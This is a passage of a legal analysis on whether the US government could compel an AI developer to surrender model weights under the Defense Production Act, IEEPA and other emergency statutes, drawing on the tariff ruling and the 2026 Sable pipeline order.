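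Levin is right that the major questions doctrine mattered little in this case, but the ruling can still help a company challenge officials. Kagan considered how Congress usually delegates a power and whether any President had claimed it before, which are also two of the main questions under the doctrine. Six justices have now treated these questions as part of ordinary interpretation, so a company can raise them even if a judge refuses to apply the doctrine, as a judge might well do in a national security case.

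### Whether the doctrine covers the President

Before the tariff case, appeals courts disagreed about whether the doctrine applies to the President or only to agencies. The dispute arose from President Biden's September 2021 order requiring federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. He relied on a 1949 law on government purchasing, which lets the President issue policies that he "considers necessary" to carry it out. That wording is close to the DPA's, and both laws involve the government acting partly as a customer.

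In *Louisiana v. Biden* (December 2022), a divided panel of the Fifth Circuit treated the contractor rule as a major question, even though the President had issued the order himself, and found no clear authorization for it. In *Mayes v. Biden* (April 2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the doctrine does not apply to the President. It reasoned that the doctrine guards against unaccountable agencies taking power, whereas voters can hold a President to account. President Biden withdrew the requirement in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its ruling because there was nothing left to decide.

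The Ninth Circuit's distinction is hard to defend after *Learning Resources*. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine directly to the President. The three dissenters did not rely on a presidential exemption, an obvious argument if they had believed in one. Kavanaugh described the doctrine as a limit on the "Executive Branch" and gave other reasons for not applying it. So six justices seem to accept that the doctrine can apply to a President, although no majority opinion has held this.

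The doctrine's logic also favors the Fifth Circuit's view. If its purpose is to protect Congress's power to make laws, it shouldn't matter who is taking that power. Gorsuch thought Presidents were the greater danger, since they can veto any attempt by Congress to take it back. The government would have particular difficulty arguing that Presidents are exempt in the case of the example order, because an official signed it using delegated power. Even if Presidents were exempt, a court would still have to decide whether they could pass the exemption on to department heads.

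### Whether national security is an exception

This exception is much more promising for the government. Kavanaugh first set it out in a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), in which the Court upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. He noted that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The doctrine rests on an assumption that Congress wants to keep major decisions for itself, he argued, and in those fields Congress usually wants to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility". No other justice joined that opinion, but Thomas and Alito joined him on foreign affairs in the tariff case, so the position now has three votes.

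Roberts rejected the exception only for tariffs. He agreed that Congress may intend to give the President wide discretion in many security matters, but the government had conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Roberts expected Congress to be careful with its tariff power "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". A government lawyer defending an order for military supplies would quote those words to argue that the question is still open.

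Gorsuch proposed asking whether the Constitution gives the President some independent power over the matter. He accepted that the doctrine may have less force where the President and Congress have overlapping powers, such as over the armed forces, which Congress raises and regulates and the President commands. He thought this explained the older cases that Kavanaugh relied on. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), for instance, the leading opinion let the President detain enemy fighters under a general authorization to use force, because detaining them is a normal part of waging war.

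Gorsuch also thought Kavanaugh's exception had no clear limits. The Court had applied the doctrine in cases about climate change and the pandemic, though both had worldwide effects. Kavanaugh replied that Gorsuch's test would be "jurisprudentially chaotic", because judges would have to work out in each case which powers belong to the President. Each identified a real weakness in the other's test, and the example order would expose both.

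Under Kavanaugh's approach, the order has a strong claim to the exception because a foreign attacker has damaged the grid and the official has found that the model is necessary for the national defense. The order's effect on an American company would not matter much, since Kavanaugh would apply the exception even when a measure has significant effects at home. But if a national defense finding is enough, almost any DPA order would qualify, because the Act always requires a national defense purpose.

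Gorsuch's test is less favorable to the government. Using a model to direct troops may fall within the President's own power as commander in chief, but the argument is weaker for getting the model from an unwilling supplier, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies. The company's best authority on that point is the Supreme Court's decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. Citing only the DPA in the order would also weaken the government's position, because it suggests that the government's authority comes from Congress. The exception would be hardest to justify for Version C, sole government custody, at least where it controls what civilians can buy.

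These differences could decide which method the Court uses. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not use the major questions doctrine even for tariffs. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would probably not use it for a demand they regarded as a matter of national security. Barrett looks for the most natural reading in every case. So as many as seven justices might decide Version B without requiring unusually clear statutory language, and Roberts has left open the possibility of joining them.

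That would help the government, but it would not win the case. The Court would return to the ordinary meaning of the DPA, which slightly favors the company on Version B. The company's lawyers should therefore argue first that the government has misread the Act, and use the major questions doctrine as a second argument for the justices who want it.

### From tariffs to model weights

The government would first point out that the order taxes nobody. Roberts wrote that the reasons for requiring clear authorization apply "with particular force" when a President claims Congress's power over public money. The company could answer that an order with no agreed price also commits public money, perhaps a lot of it. But every DPA order costs the government money, and Congress plainly expected that when it passed the Act.

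The tariffs also failed because they did not fit with the rest of IEEPA, which is about blocking and controlling transactions. The DPA's main purpose is to make private companies supply the government, so a demand for supply does not stand out there as a tax did among Kagan's 99 powers. This fully answers the objection about fit for Version A, priority access. It only partly answers the objection for Version B, because the parties would still disagree about whether the DPA covers supplying something the company has never offered to anyone.

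All six justices in the majority joined the passage that is most useful to the government. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), the Court had let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law that mentioned only adjusting imports. Roberts explained that this law allowed charges and IEEPA did not partly because the older law let the President take such action "as he deems necessary", which Roberts called "sweeping, discretion-conferring language" that IEEPA lacks. The DPA has similar language in both its priorities and allocations powers.

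The company can reply that those words described the action itself in the 1976 case, but do not govern what counts as "materials" in the allocations power. This reply is weaker against the priorities power.

The other reply is that Roberts also relied on a mention of duties in another part of the older law, which made it natural to read the law as allowing them. The nearest equivalent in the DPA was the requisition title, which lapsed in 1953. If the mention of duties helped President Ford, the lapse of that title should count against an official who wants to take property now.

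The tariff ruling also supports the company's argument that a broad reading of "allocate" would have made the requisition title pointless. Kagan similarly objected that the government's reading of IEEPA would have made the limits in other tariff laws pointless.

The majority's answer to the "milder step" argument would help the company too. Under Version A, the government could in principle reserve nearly all of a model's capacity for itself. Its lawyers might argue that taking a copy is less intrusive, because the company's other customers would hardly notice. The company would answer that a copy is different in kind, because it would let the government use the model without the company.

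Other cases will show whether judges treat the ruling as mainly about taxes. One of them, *Axle of Dearborn v. Department of Commerce*, was already pending in the trade court when the Supreme Court ruled. In that case, a company is challenging the President's use of IEEPA to suspend a rule that lets in shipments worth up to $800 per person per day without duty. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump kept the suspension in place after losing on tariffs. The challenge is still about import duties, but it concerns removing an exemption rather than creating a tariff. A judge who found the suspension unlawful would extend *Learning Resources* beyond its exact holding, though not nearly as far as an AI company would need.

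Kavanaugh's prediction about other statutes soon proved at least partly right. After the ruling, President Trump announced new tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no President had used for tariffs before his second term. Section 122 limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days, and it covers "balance-of-payments deficits", which the government had earlier told the Federal Circuit were different from trade deficits. By July, challengers were back in court over tariffs the President had reimposed under other laws. If an AI company defeated an order under the DPA, officials would probably make the same demand under another old statute and accept its limits.

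## The 2026 pipeline order that a court upheld

On 13 March 2026, three weeks after the tariff ruling, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the DPA to order the oil company Sable Offshore to restart a California pipeline that had carried no oil since a spill in 2015. California sued, and in August a federal judge refused to block the order and held that it overrides conflicting state law. The case is the closest recent test of a new use of the Act's compulsory powers, and a government lawyer defending the example order would certainly cite it. It would help the government less than the result suggests, mainly because Sable had asked for the order.

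### Why a company wanted to be compelled

The pipeline broke near Refugio State Beach in May 2015 and spilled nearly 3,000 barrels of crude oil. The federal government and several California agencies sued the owner, Plains All American Pipeline. They settled in 2020 through a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The decree required Plains to get permission from California's State Fire Marshal before restarting the pipeline, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Plains All American Pipeline L.P.*

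Sable took over the pipeline and the offshore platforms that feed it and agreed by contract to follow the decree. KEYT's *Federal Judge Modifies Prior Court Agreement to Allow Continued Oil Production Locally* reports that ExxonMobil lent Sable $622 million for the purchase and could take the assets back if Sable failed to restart production. In October 2025, the Fire Marshal found that Sable still had work to do before a restart.

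Sable then turned to the federal government. In December, the federal pipeline safety agency agreed with Sable that the pipeline was an interstate one under federal control, and approved a restart. Sable also wrote to the Energy Department on 12 December to request a DPA order requiring it to operate. Sable expected the order to free it from the state's requirements.

### The Justice Department's opinion

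The Energy Department asked the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, whether Sable was right. The Office agreed with Sable on 3 March, and Sable's shares rose sharply, the Santa Barbara Independent reported. The Office's opinions guide federal officials but do not bind courts.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) starts from the constitutional rule that federal law prevails over, or preempts, conflicting state law. An order that an official issues under a power from Congress counts as federal law, so it can preempt state law as long as the official stays within that power. In the Office's view, Congress does not have to mention state law when it grants the power. The Office cited *Loper Bright* for the rule that courts must find the best reading of the statute,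 and did not claim deference for its own reading.

The Office next argued that section 101 of the DPA authorizes an order to produce and move oil. It started with the allocations power, reasoning that crude oil is a material, producing and transporting it is a service, and the pipeline is a facility because it is an improvement to land.

The Office argued that the President can allocate "productive capacity itself", because the President may allocate services as well as materials, and services include any effort needed for "production". This was its answer to the obvious objection that to "allocate" means to distribute what already exists, not to make a company produce more. The Office added that Congress modeled the DPA on laws from the Second World War, and that the DPA's stated aims would mean little if the President "could only shuffle existing inventory". It also cited a Texas federal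 court that had read the allocations power to let the President keep meat plants open during the pandemic.

This reading would help the government defend Version B, the delivered copy. If the President can allocate a company's capacity to do work, the company's argument that copying a file does not divide a supply is much weaker. The Office also quoted a Commerce rule under which an allocation order can make a company "take or refrain from taking certain actions", and an official might cite the word "refrain" to support Version C, sole government custody. But the Office was explaining why the government could tell an oil company to produce oil. Its reasoning does not show that model weights are a material, and its argument about facilities does not apply to them.

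The Office was more cautious about the priorities power. The President could put Sable's oil contracts ahead of its other work and name the state laws that his order would override. If he did not name them, the order would override a state law only where Sable could not obey both. A third route was section 101(c), on energy supplies, which requires no finding about national defense.

The Office also read section 707, which protects companies from "damages or penalties" for complying with a DPA order, as an express statement that DPA orders displace liability under state law. It compared this protection to the defense of necessity, which excuses a person who damages property to prevent a public disaster.

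The remaining obstacle was the consent decree, which was harder to override because it was a federal court order. The Office offered three ways around it. Section 707 would protect Sable from penalties for breaking the decree, including jail for contempt of court. The decree also excused failures caused by events beyond the owner's control, and a DPA order could be such an event. Finally, a court must modify a decree that requires something federal law has since forbidden.

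Two other points in the opinion matter for AI companies. The Office argued that courts probably cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to review a finding of necessity, relying on *Webster v. Doe*, the CIA dismissal case. It also stressed that the DPA "is not an 'emergency' statute", so the President can use it when there is no emergency. Under that reading, the government would not have to prove that the grid attack was an emergency. But the reading also broadens the power the government claims, which would help a company argue that the order raises a major question.

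The Office did not mention the major questions doctrine or *Learning Resources*, the tariff ruling that the Supreme Court had issued 11 days earlier. It did cite an older case for the "broad authority" that IEEPA gives the President, an odd choice so soon after that ruling. The omission makes the opinion a poor guide to how a court would now treat an unusual demand under the DPA.

### The order and the first rulings

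Wright's order of 13 March, the "Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order", used both main powers. The Department of Energy, in *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026), blamed California's policies for leaving the region and US forces dependent on foreign oil. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order adjusting who could exercise his DPA powers. Sable began pumping the next day, although a state court injunction still barred it from doing so.

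California first asked the federal court that oversaw the consent decree for an emergency order. Judge Stephen Wilson refused a week later, on 23 March. At the end of the month, the state sued Wright and the Energy Department, claiming that they had violated the APA, the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government.

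Sable did worse in state court, where it asked Judge Donna Geck of the Santa Barbara Superior Court to lift the injunction. It argued that the DPA order overrode California's requirements, including court orders. Geck refused on 17 April. According to her conclusions, as reproduced by the industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy, Sable had not persuaded her that the DPA order removed the need to comply with the consent decree, which required approval from the Fire Marshal, who had to follow state procedures. She relied heavily on a federal court's order, so her ruling is weak evidence that the DPA cannot override state law. Sable kept pumping, and Geck scheduled the question of contempt for 22 May.

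On 1 May, California asked Wilson for a preliminary injunction against Wright's order. The state argued that nothing in the DPA lets a federal official order a company to defy generally applicable state laws, according to Mealey's *California Seeks Stay Of Energy Secretary’s Order Restarting Santa Ynez Unit* (2026).

Wilson did not rule on that argument in May. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright* shows that his late-May orders were procedural. He let Sable join the case as a defendant on 20 May, postponed the hearing by a week on 27 May, and refused on 28 May to let environmental groups join on California's side.

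On 14 May, a federal court ruled for the government in a different lawsuit, dismissing a challenge to the revised plan for Sable's offshore drilling, as Bloomberg Law's *Sable’s Revised Platform Permits Lawfully Approved, Judge Says* (2026) reported. The Justice Department praised the decision for following *Loper Bright*, but the court was interpreting the law on offshore drilling, so its decision is not evidence of how *Loper Bright* applies to the DPA.

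### A narrower reading in July

Another federal judge in the same district, Dolly Gee, considered the DPA on 14 July. Sable had sued Santa Barbara County for refusing it permits, arguing that the refusal kept it from obeying Wright's order. Gee dismissed the suit but left Sable free to file it again.

*Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that Gee faulted Sable for identifying no existing contracts or orders that would have to wait behind the prioritized ones, and for suggesting that the DPA does not require any. Her reasoning supports the developer's argument that Version B does not fit the priorities power, because a demand for the weights would displace no other orders. But Gee did not decide whether the DPA overrides state law, and her comments came in a dispute about permits.

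### What Judge Wilson decided

Wilson's order of 19 August covered several related cases. He denied California a preliminary injunction against Wright's order. Sable had separately sued over the state parks department's efforts to stop it, and in that case Wilson entered a final declaration that the department could not take legal action to prevent Sable from obeying Wright's order.

He read the DPA broadly, calling it a "significant statutory grant of authority to the executive", with wide discretion to compel private industry. Legal Newsline quotes him as writing that states would have "de facto vetoes" over the President if they could block DPA orders by enforcing their own laws. He concluded that Wright's order preempts any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to operate the pipeline.

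Wilson also rejected California's argument that Congress never meant the DPA to displace state law in this way. According to Goldberg, he found that the Act explicitly lets the President compel private parties to allocate resources and "also implicitly provides authority to preempt state law". A judge who required a clear statement from Congress before displacing state law could hardly have accepted an implied power to do it. But preemption was the only power Wilson found to be implied, and a developer would be disputing the scope of the express power to compel.

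Lawyers had expected *Loper Bright* to matter. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Goldberg that the government deserved "no deference for its novel interpretation" after that ruling. In their detailed accounts, Goldberg and KEYT do not report that Wilson discussed *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine. A lawyer would need to check the full order before citing it as a rejection of either argument.

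But Wilson rejected Sable's argument, adopted from the Justice Department, that section 707 excused it from penalties for breaking the consent decree. He wrote that "no reasonable interpretation" of the section protects a company that violates a federal court's order. He found that Sable had broken the decree "without justification" and fined it $1.449 million for operating the pipeline without the Fire Marshal's approval.

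But Wilson also gave the government most of what it wanted by changing the decree. He cited the pipeline's new owner, the national energy emergency and the DPA order itself as changed circumstances, and replaced the Fire Marshal with the federal pipeline agency. California had objected that the government should not be able to rely on changed circumstances it had created. Wilson answered that in the case California cited, the government was a defendant trying to escape its duties, while here it was a plaintiff seeking more responsibility. He kept the safety standards that apply after a restart, including some from California law, and made the federal agency enforce them. He acknowledged that this was "unusual" (Farah, 2026, *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*).

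Both parts of that ruling could matter to a developer that wins a temporary restraining order (TRO). Suppose the TRO forbids the developer and its cloud partner from handing over the weights, and an official then issues a second DPA order to the cloud partner. On Wilson's reading, section 707 would not protect the cloud partner if it violated the TRO to obey that order. The government would have to ask the judge to change the TRO, though it could cite its own emergency order as a reason.

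### How much the ruling helps a demand for weights

The case helps the government most by showing that a court accepted a novel DPA order six months after *Learning Resources*. Wright's order also intruded on state law much more than a demand for one company's weights would, and Justice Gorsuch treats such intrusion as a sign of a major question. Wilson's declaration against the parks department rested on what he called Wright's "allocation order", so the little-used allocations power has recent support from a court.

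Wilson also did not test whether the country faced an energy emergency. He accepted that there was a "clear and present national security interest" and worried about delay. A judge would probably be at least as willing to accept an official's word after a foreign attack on the power grid.

But nobody in the case had much reason to argue that the DPA cannot force an unwilling company to do something new. Sable wanted to restart the pipeline and intervened to defend the order. The main challenger, a state, was protecting its own laws and its role under the consent decree. Wilson's remarks about the power to compel private industry are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if a company had fought being compelled and lost.

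The order also required Sable to use the pipeline for its ordinary purpose, transporting oil. Crude oil is plainly a raw material, and Sable had bought the system to sell oil. Sable kept the pipeline and its platforms, and said it had made its first sales to Chevron. The order protected Sable's property, because restarting the pipeline kept ExxonMobil from taking the assets back. A developer facing Version B, by contrast, would lose exclusive control of model weights it had never offered for sale.

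The case therefore best fits Version A, priority access, which also directs an existing business to keep doing what it does. The government hardly needs more support for that version. For Version B, the ruling supports a broad reading of "allocate" but leaves open whether weights are something the President can allocate. It provides almost no support for Version C, because Wright never tried to take anything from Sable.

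Preemption would be a minor issue in a dispute over weights. If a developer argued that state trade secret law or a customer contract barred it from handing over a copy, the government could cite Wilson's ruling. But the developer's main argument would be that Congress never gave the President the power to demand the weights, and an order that exceeds the DPA cannot override state law.

### The appeal

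California appealed to the Ninth Circuit the day after the ruling. The state's opening brief was due on 18 September and the government's response on 16 October. The Clearinghouse's docket, updated in mid-November, listed no decision on the appeal. The Fire Marshal had also asked Wilson to reconsider giving the federal agency control, and that request was still pending in November.

The outcome is hard to predict. Experts told Goldberg they could not recall any federal appeals court deciding whether the DPA can override state laws on energy projects. Jacobi said no court had read the DPA's effect on state law as broadly as Wilson did, and he saw tension between Wilson's ruling and Gee's. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was not sure the two rulings conflict and called the issue "unsettled".

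The Ninth Circuit could decide the appeal on state law alone, without saying much about what the President can demand from a company. But if it adopts Gee's view that a priority order must have competing orders to displace, the priorities power would be harder to use for Version B. If it agrees with the Justice Department that the President can allocate productive capacity, the allocations power would become the better option. Either ruling would bind federal trial judges in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters.

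## Other old emergency statutes a demand might cite

An official who doubted that the DPA covers model weights, or who wanted the weights after the DPA's powers had lapsed, could turn to another law. Four are broad enough to be worth citing, and none has an expiry date. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what each one means.

### IEEPA and the power to compel a transfer

IEEPA is the easiest of the four to trigger. The President only has to declare an emergency over a largely foreign threat, and a foreign attack on the power grid clearly qualifies. Presidents had declared 69 such emergencies by January 2024, and 39 were still in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Presidents have mostly used the Act for sanctions.

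The government would begin with the wording of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, which lets the President "direct and compel" a "transfer" of certain property. Handing over a file is a transfer, so these words fit Version B, the delivered copy, better than they fit tariffs. In the tariff case, the government itself described "compel" and "prohibit" as opposite ends of the Act's range of powers, and a compelled transfer is at the "compel" end.

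The government also has a precedent in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To carry out an agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis, the President had canceled creditors' claims on Iranian assets in the United States and ordered the holders to send the assets to Iran. The U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA authorized both steps.

But those assets were Iranian and went back to Iran. In the tariff ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow" and described IEEPA's verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An order that makes an American company give its own property to American officials fits neither description well.

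The Act's confiscation clause is another problem for the government. When the United States is in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack, the President may confiscate property and give title to an agency he chooses. The grid attack might meet that condition, but the clause covers only the property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that planned, aided or took part in the attack. Congress would hardly have needed this clause if "direct and compel" already let the President take any property with a foreign interest for the government's own use. The company could make this argument alongside its similar one about the DPA's lapsed requisition power.

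### Whether foreigners have an interest in the weights

IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". The company might first argue that the weights are not property, but a recent case suggests that argument would fail.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the Fifth Circuit considered sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency and ran partly on code that nobody could change or switch off. The court applied *Loper Bright* and gave no special deference to the Treasury's definition of property. It held that property must be capable of being owned, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*. Nobody could keep others from using the code, so it was not property, and the Treasury had exceeded its powers. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot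 Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that this reasoning would not seem to protect a network whose operators keep some control. A closed developer controls its weights completely, and stressing the value of that exclusive control would strengthen the case that the weights are property.

The dispute would be about the foreign interest. Suppose a foreign sovereign wealth fund owns 5 percent of the developer. The government would argue that "any interest" is an extremely broad phrase and covers an investor's financial interest in the company's main asset. The company would answer that it owns the weights and the fund owns only shares in the company. The government's reading would also bring most large American companies within IEEPA, since nearly all of them have some foreign shareholders. A judge who noticed that would probably look for a narrower reading, with or without the major questions doctrine.

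Foreign customers are an even weaker basis. Their contractual right to send requests and receive answers gives them no stake in the weights. A foreign lender with a legal claim on the weights as collateral would have a stake, as would a foreign partner that co-owned the model. If the developer had either, the government would have a serious argument for Version B, though it would still have to explain why it should receive the property.

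IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" would give the company only limited help. It bars the President from using the Act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of such materials in any format. Weights may well be information, but Version B compels a delivery inside the United States rather than an import or export. The exemption is more relevant to Version C, sole government custody, because that would stop the developer from serving customers abroad, but it doesn't cover exports that the government controls under certain export laws.

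IEEPA's exemption for informational materials may already have influenced which laws officials choose. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on export-control law when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that basis uncertain but IEEPA "even shakier", partly because of the exemption. It notes that one company suing over the June order has argued that the model and its outputs are informational materials.

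IEEPA also lets the President require "books of account, records, contracts, letters, memoranda, or other papers" about foreign-interest property. That list fits weights even less well than the DPA's information power does. A court would probably reject Version B under IEEPA unless a foreigner had a direct legal stake in the weights, and would almost certainly reject Version C. Simply refusing would still be risky for a developer, because a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

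### Section 18 of the Selective Service Act

Congress passed the Selective Service Act of 1948 mainly to draft soldiers, but section 18 lets the President order "articles or materials" from any company able to produce them when prompt delivery is in the interest of national security. The company must put the order ahead of all others. If it refuses, the government may take "immediate possession" of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and run it to produce the goods. Willful refusal is also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison.

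The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* lets the President place orders without a war or declared emergency, but only for items that Congress has authorized the government to buy "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the former Atomic Energy Commission. The government could point to a defense budget line for AI and say that only the military would use its copy. But the example order responds to a broken civilian grid, and if engineers at power companies are going to use the model, the purchase is not exclusively for the armed forces. The official would have a stronger case asking for a model to keep military bases running.

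Cost is another obstacle, because if an order requires payments of more than $25 million, the President must notify the armed services committees of both chambers and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. Either chamber can then disapprove. The Supreme Court struck down a similar one-house veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so the disapproval power is probably unenforceable, but the notice and waiting requirements could survive. A copy of a frontier model's weights is very likely worth more than $25 million. The official might argue that an order with no price does not yet require any payment, but that argument is weak because section 18 requires "fair and just compensation". Even if the argument succeeded, the weights would still have to be an article or a material, and section 18 does not mention services or technical information.

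There is little record of the power being used. President Truman did not use it when he seized the steel mills in 1952, although the last paragraph of section 18 deals specifically with steel. In ruling against him, the Supreme Court noted that two statutes, including section 18, did authorize seizures, but that the government admitted it had not met their conditions. In January 1991, just before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders, and the notes in the U.S. Code list nothing later.

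Version B would therefore probably fail under section 18. Version C has no support in the text. The government may possess a facility, but it must pay "rental," which implies that the possession is temporary.

### Title 10 and orders in wartime

The industrial mobilization statute is the most promising of the four for the government. It used to be section 2538 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, and is now section 4882, *Industrial mobilization*. "In time of war or when war is imminent", the President may order "necessary products or materials of the type usually produced or capable of being produced" by a company.

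Those words answer the developer's best objection to a DPA order, which is that it has never sold its weights. Title 10 requires only that the company be able to produce the item, and the developer has already produced the weights. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, wanted Congress to say clearly when companies must supply products they do not ordinarily supply, and Congress came close to doing so in this statute. Since 1994 the President has been able to act through the head of any department, so the Energy Secretary could sign an order meant to restore the grid.

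The company could still argue that Congress had factories in mind. The section's title refers to industry, and its seizure clause covers plants that make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". But the ordering clause is broader, and "products" is an ordinary word for things a company makes. A judge could accept Version B on a natural reading of this text.

The section's trigger is unclear because the text does not specify whether Congress must declare war, which it has not done since the Second World War. Just Security's *What are “Wartime Authorities” and When Can the President Use Them?* (2025) argues that whether a country is at war depends on the facts, not on what its leaders call the situation. On that view, a President could not create a war by proclamation, but the government could rely on real fighting that Congress never declared to be a war.

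The 2026 war with Iran strained American stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles, and in June President Trump used the DPA to rebuild them, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). If the grid attack came during fighting like that, the government would have a good case that it was acting "in time of war". Otherwise, it would have to argue that the attack made war imminent. A judge would interpret the word "war" but would probably defer to officials on how likely war was, especially if they could show that a foreign state was behind the attack.

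Even in wartime, the section gives little support to Version C. It lets the government order products and pay for them, but not stop a supplier from making the product for others once it has filled the order.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Some people have read Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 as a "kill switch" for the internet, according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*, and senators have proposed amending it. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts 137 statutory provisions that a declared national emergency makes available. She lists powers to take over communications facilities among those most open to abuse.

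The President can use section 706 more easily for radio than for wire communication. Once he proclaims a "national emergency" of any kind, he may close a radio station, have its "apparatus and equipment" removed, or let a department use or control it. For wire communication, he must proclaim that a war or threat of war exists, and his power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. President Roosevelt had ordered federal control of radio stations in December 1941, and the order remained in force until February 1947.

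A data center is not a radio station, so a grid emergency short of a threat of war would not be enough. In wartime, the government could argue that a data center is a facility for wire communication because it receives requests and sends answers over cables. The company would say that it runs a computing service and that other companies carry the messages. The company has the better reading, because nearly every modern business answers requests over a network, and the government's reading would make banks and shops communications facilities too.

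If a court accepted the government's reading anyway, officials might call the servers "equipment" and remove them with the weights inside. But Congress tied removal to closing a facility, which keeps an enemy from using it. It provided separately for government use, and promised compensation only for "use or control". So the text does not suggest that the government may take equipment away and use it elsewhere. The section might let a wartime President shut a model down temporarily, which would serve part of Version C's purpose, but it would not give him the weights.

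### Powers to take come with conditions

| Statute | Trigger | What the government may take or control | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Dealings in property with a foreign interest; confiscation only from attackers | Probably fails | Fails |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | National security need for items Congress authorized exclusively for the forces | Articles and materials; the plant of a company that refuses | Probably fails | Fails |
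| Title 10, section 4882 | War, actual or imminent | Products and materials; the plant of a company that refuses | Could succeed in wartime | Probably fails |
| Communications Act, section 706 (radio) | Any proclaimed national emergency | Radio stations and their equipment | Fails | Fails |
| Communications Act, section 706 (wire) | War or a threat of war | Wire facilities and their equipment, for a limited time | Probably fails | Probably fails |

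When Congress has explicitly let the President take possession of private industrial property, it has named plants and facilities, required payment, and set demanding conditions. IEEPA is easier to invoke, but it does not clearly let the government take an American company's property. Radio is the one exception, since an emergency alone is enough for the government to take control of a station.

A developer could use this pattern in a DPA case too. In the tariff ruling, six justices reasoned that Congress authorizes tariffs only in plain words and within set limits. The developer would say the same of seizures. It would have a strong argument against Version C, that Congress had little reason to limit plant seizures to wartime or to companies that refuse an order, and to require the government to pay rent, if an official could already take a company's most valuable asset permanently by "allocating"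 it.

This argument is weaker against Version B. In Title 10 and section 18, the power to order goods comes first, and the government may take a plant only if the company refuses. Congress wrote about plants because they were what mattered in 1948, so its silence about files proves little. The company's better argument is that Congress knew how to let the government demand goods a company is merely "capable" of producing, and did so in a statute limited to war. The government would answer that the DPA also uses "capable" and does not require a war.

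### Whether a data center is a plant

A government lawyer might try to avoid the question of whether these statutes cover weights by proposing to seize the data center that stores them. A data center is surely a "facility" and perhaps a "plant", and whoever takes the building also has the weights inside it.

The first problem is that the government can seize only after a developer refuses a valid order, and the order must be for something the statute covers. If weights are not "articles", "materials" or "products", the developer can lawfully refuse to supply them, and the power to seize never arises.

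The building may also belong to someone else, since many developers run their models in data centers that their cloud partners own. Section 18 covers a facility "of such person," meaning the person who refused the order, and Title 10 refers to a refusal by the plant's owner or operator. A cloud company that received no order has not refused one, though the government could send it a separate order. The company would then have a good reply, because it did not make the weights and probably has no right to hand them over.

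If the developer did own the building and had refused a valid order, the government could take possession and operate it. Running the machines would mean running the model, so officials would get much more than priority access. They could decide which requests to answer and keep the company's staff away from the controls, which might be all they needed in a wartime emergency.

But a power to operate a plant in return for rent does not obviously include a right to copy the model weights stored there and keep the copy after the rental ends. A government that took over a drug factory could make the drug there, but it would need further authority to keep the formula. Controlling the building might not even let the government run the model, since the weights could be encrypted and the developer could hold the keys elsewhere.

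## Which claims a company could bring, and in which court

A company can have the better reading of the DPA and still lose because it brought the wrong claim or chose the wrong court. The Supreme Court agreed with Learning Resources about tariffs and still ordered the dismissal of its suit. The bigger risk for an AI developer is that it can only get money. If a judge thinks the government may lawfully take a copy of the weights and pay for it, the judge will normally allow this and leave the developer to sue for payment.

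### Who signs the order

A company would usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people harmed by an agency ask a federal district court to set aside the agency's action, including on the ground that the agency exceeded its powers. But in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), a dispute over the census, the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency", so a company could not use the APA to challenge a demand signed by the President himself.

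An official, not the President, signs the example order, so the developer can sue the official's department under the APA. The government might object that the official is exercising the President's own power and should be exempt from the APA, as the President is. Some trial judges have accepted that argument for permits to build pipelines and bridges across the border. But Presidents had claimed part of the power to grant those permits directly from the Constitution, while the DPA's powers come from Congress. Congress also exempted DPA regulations from part of the APA, which would have been unnecessary if officials using the DPA were already exempt from all of it.

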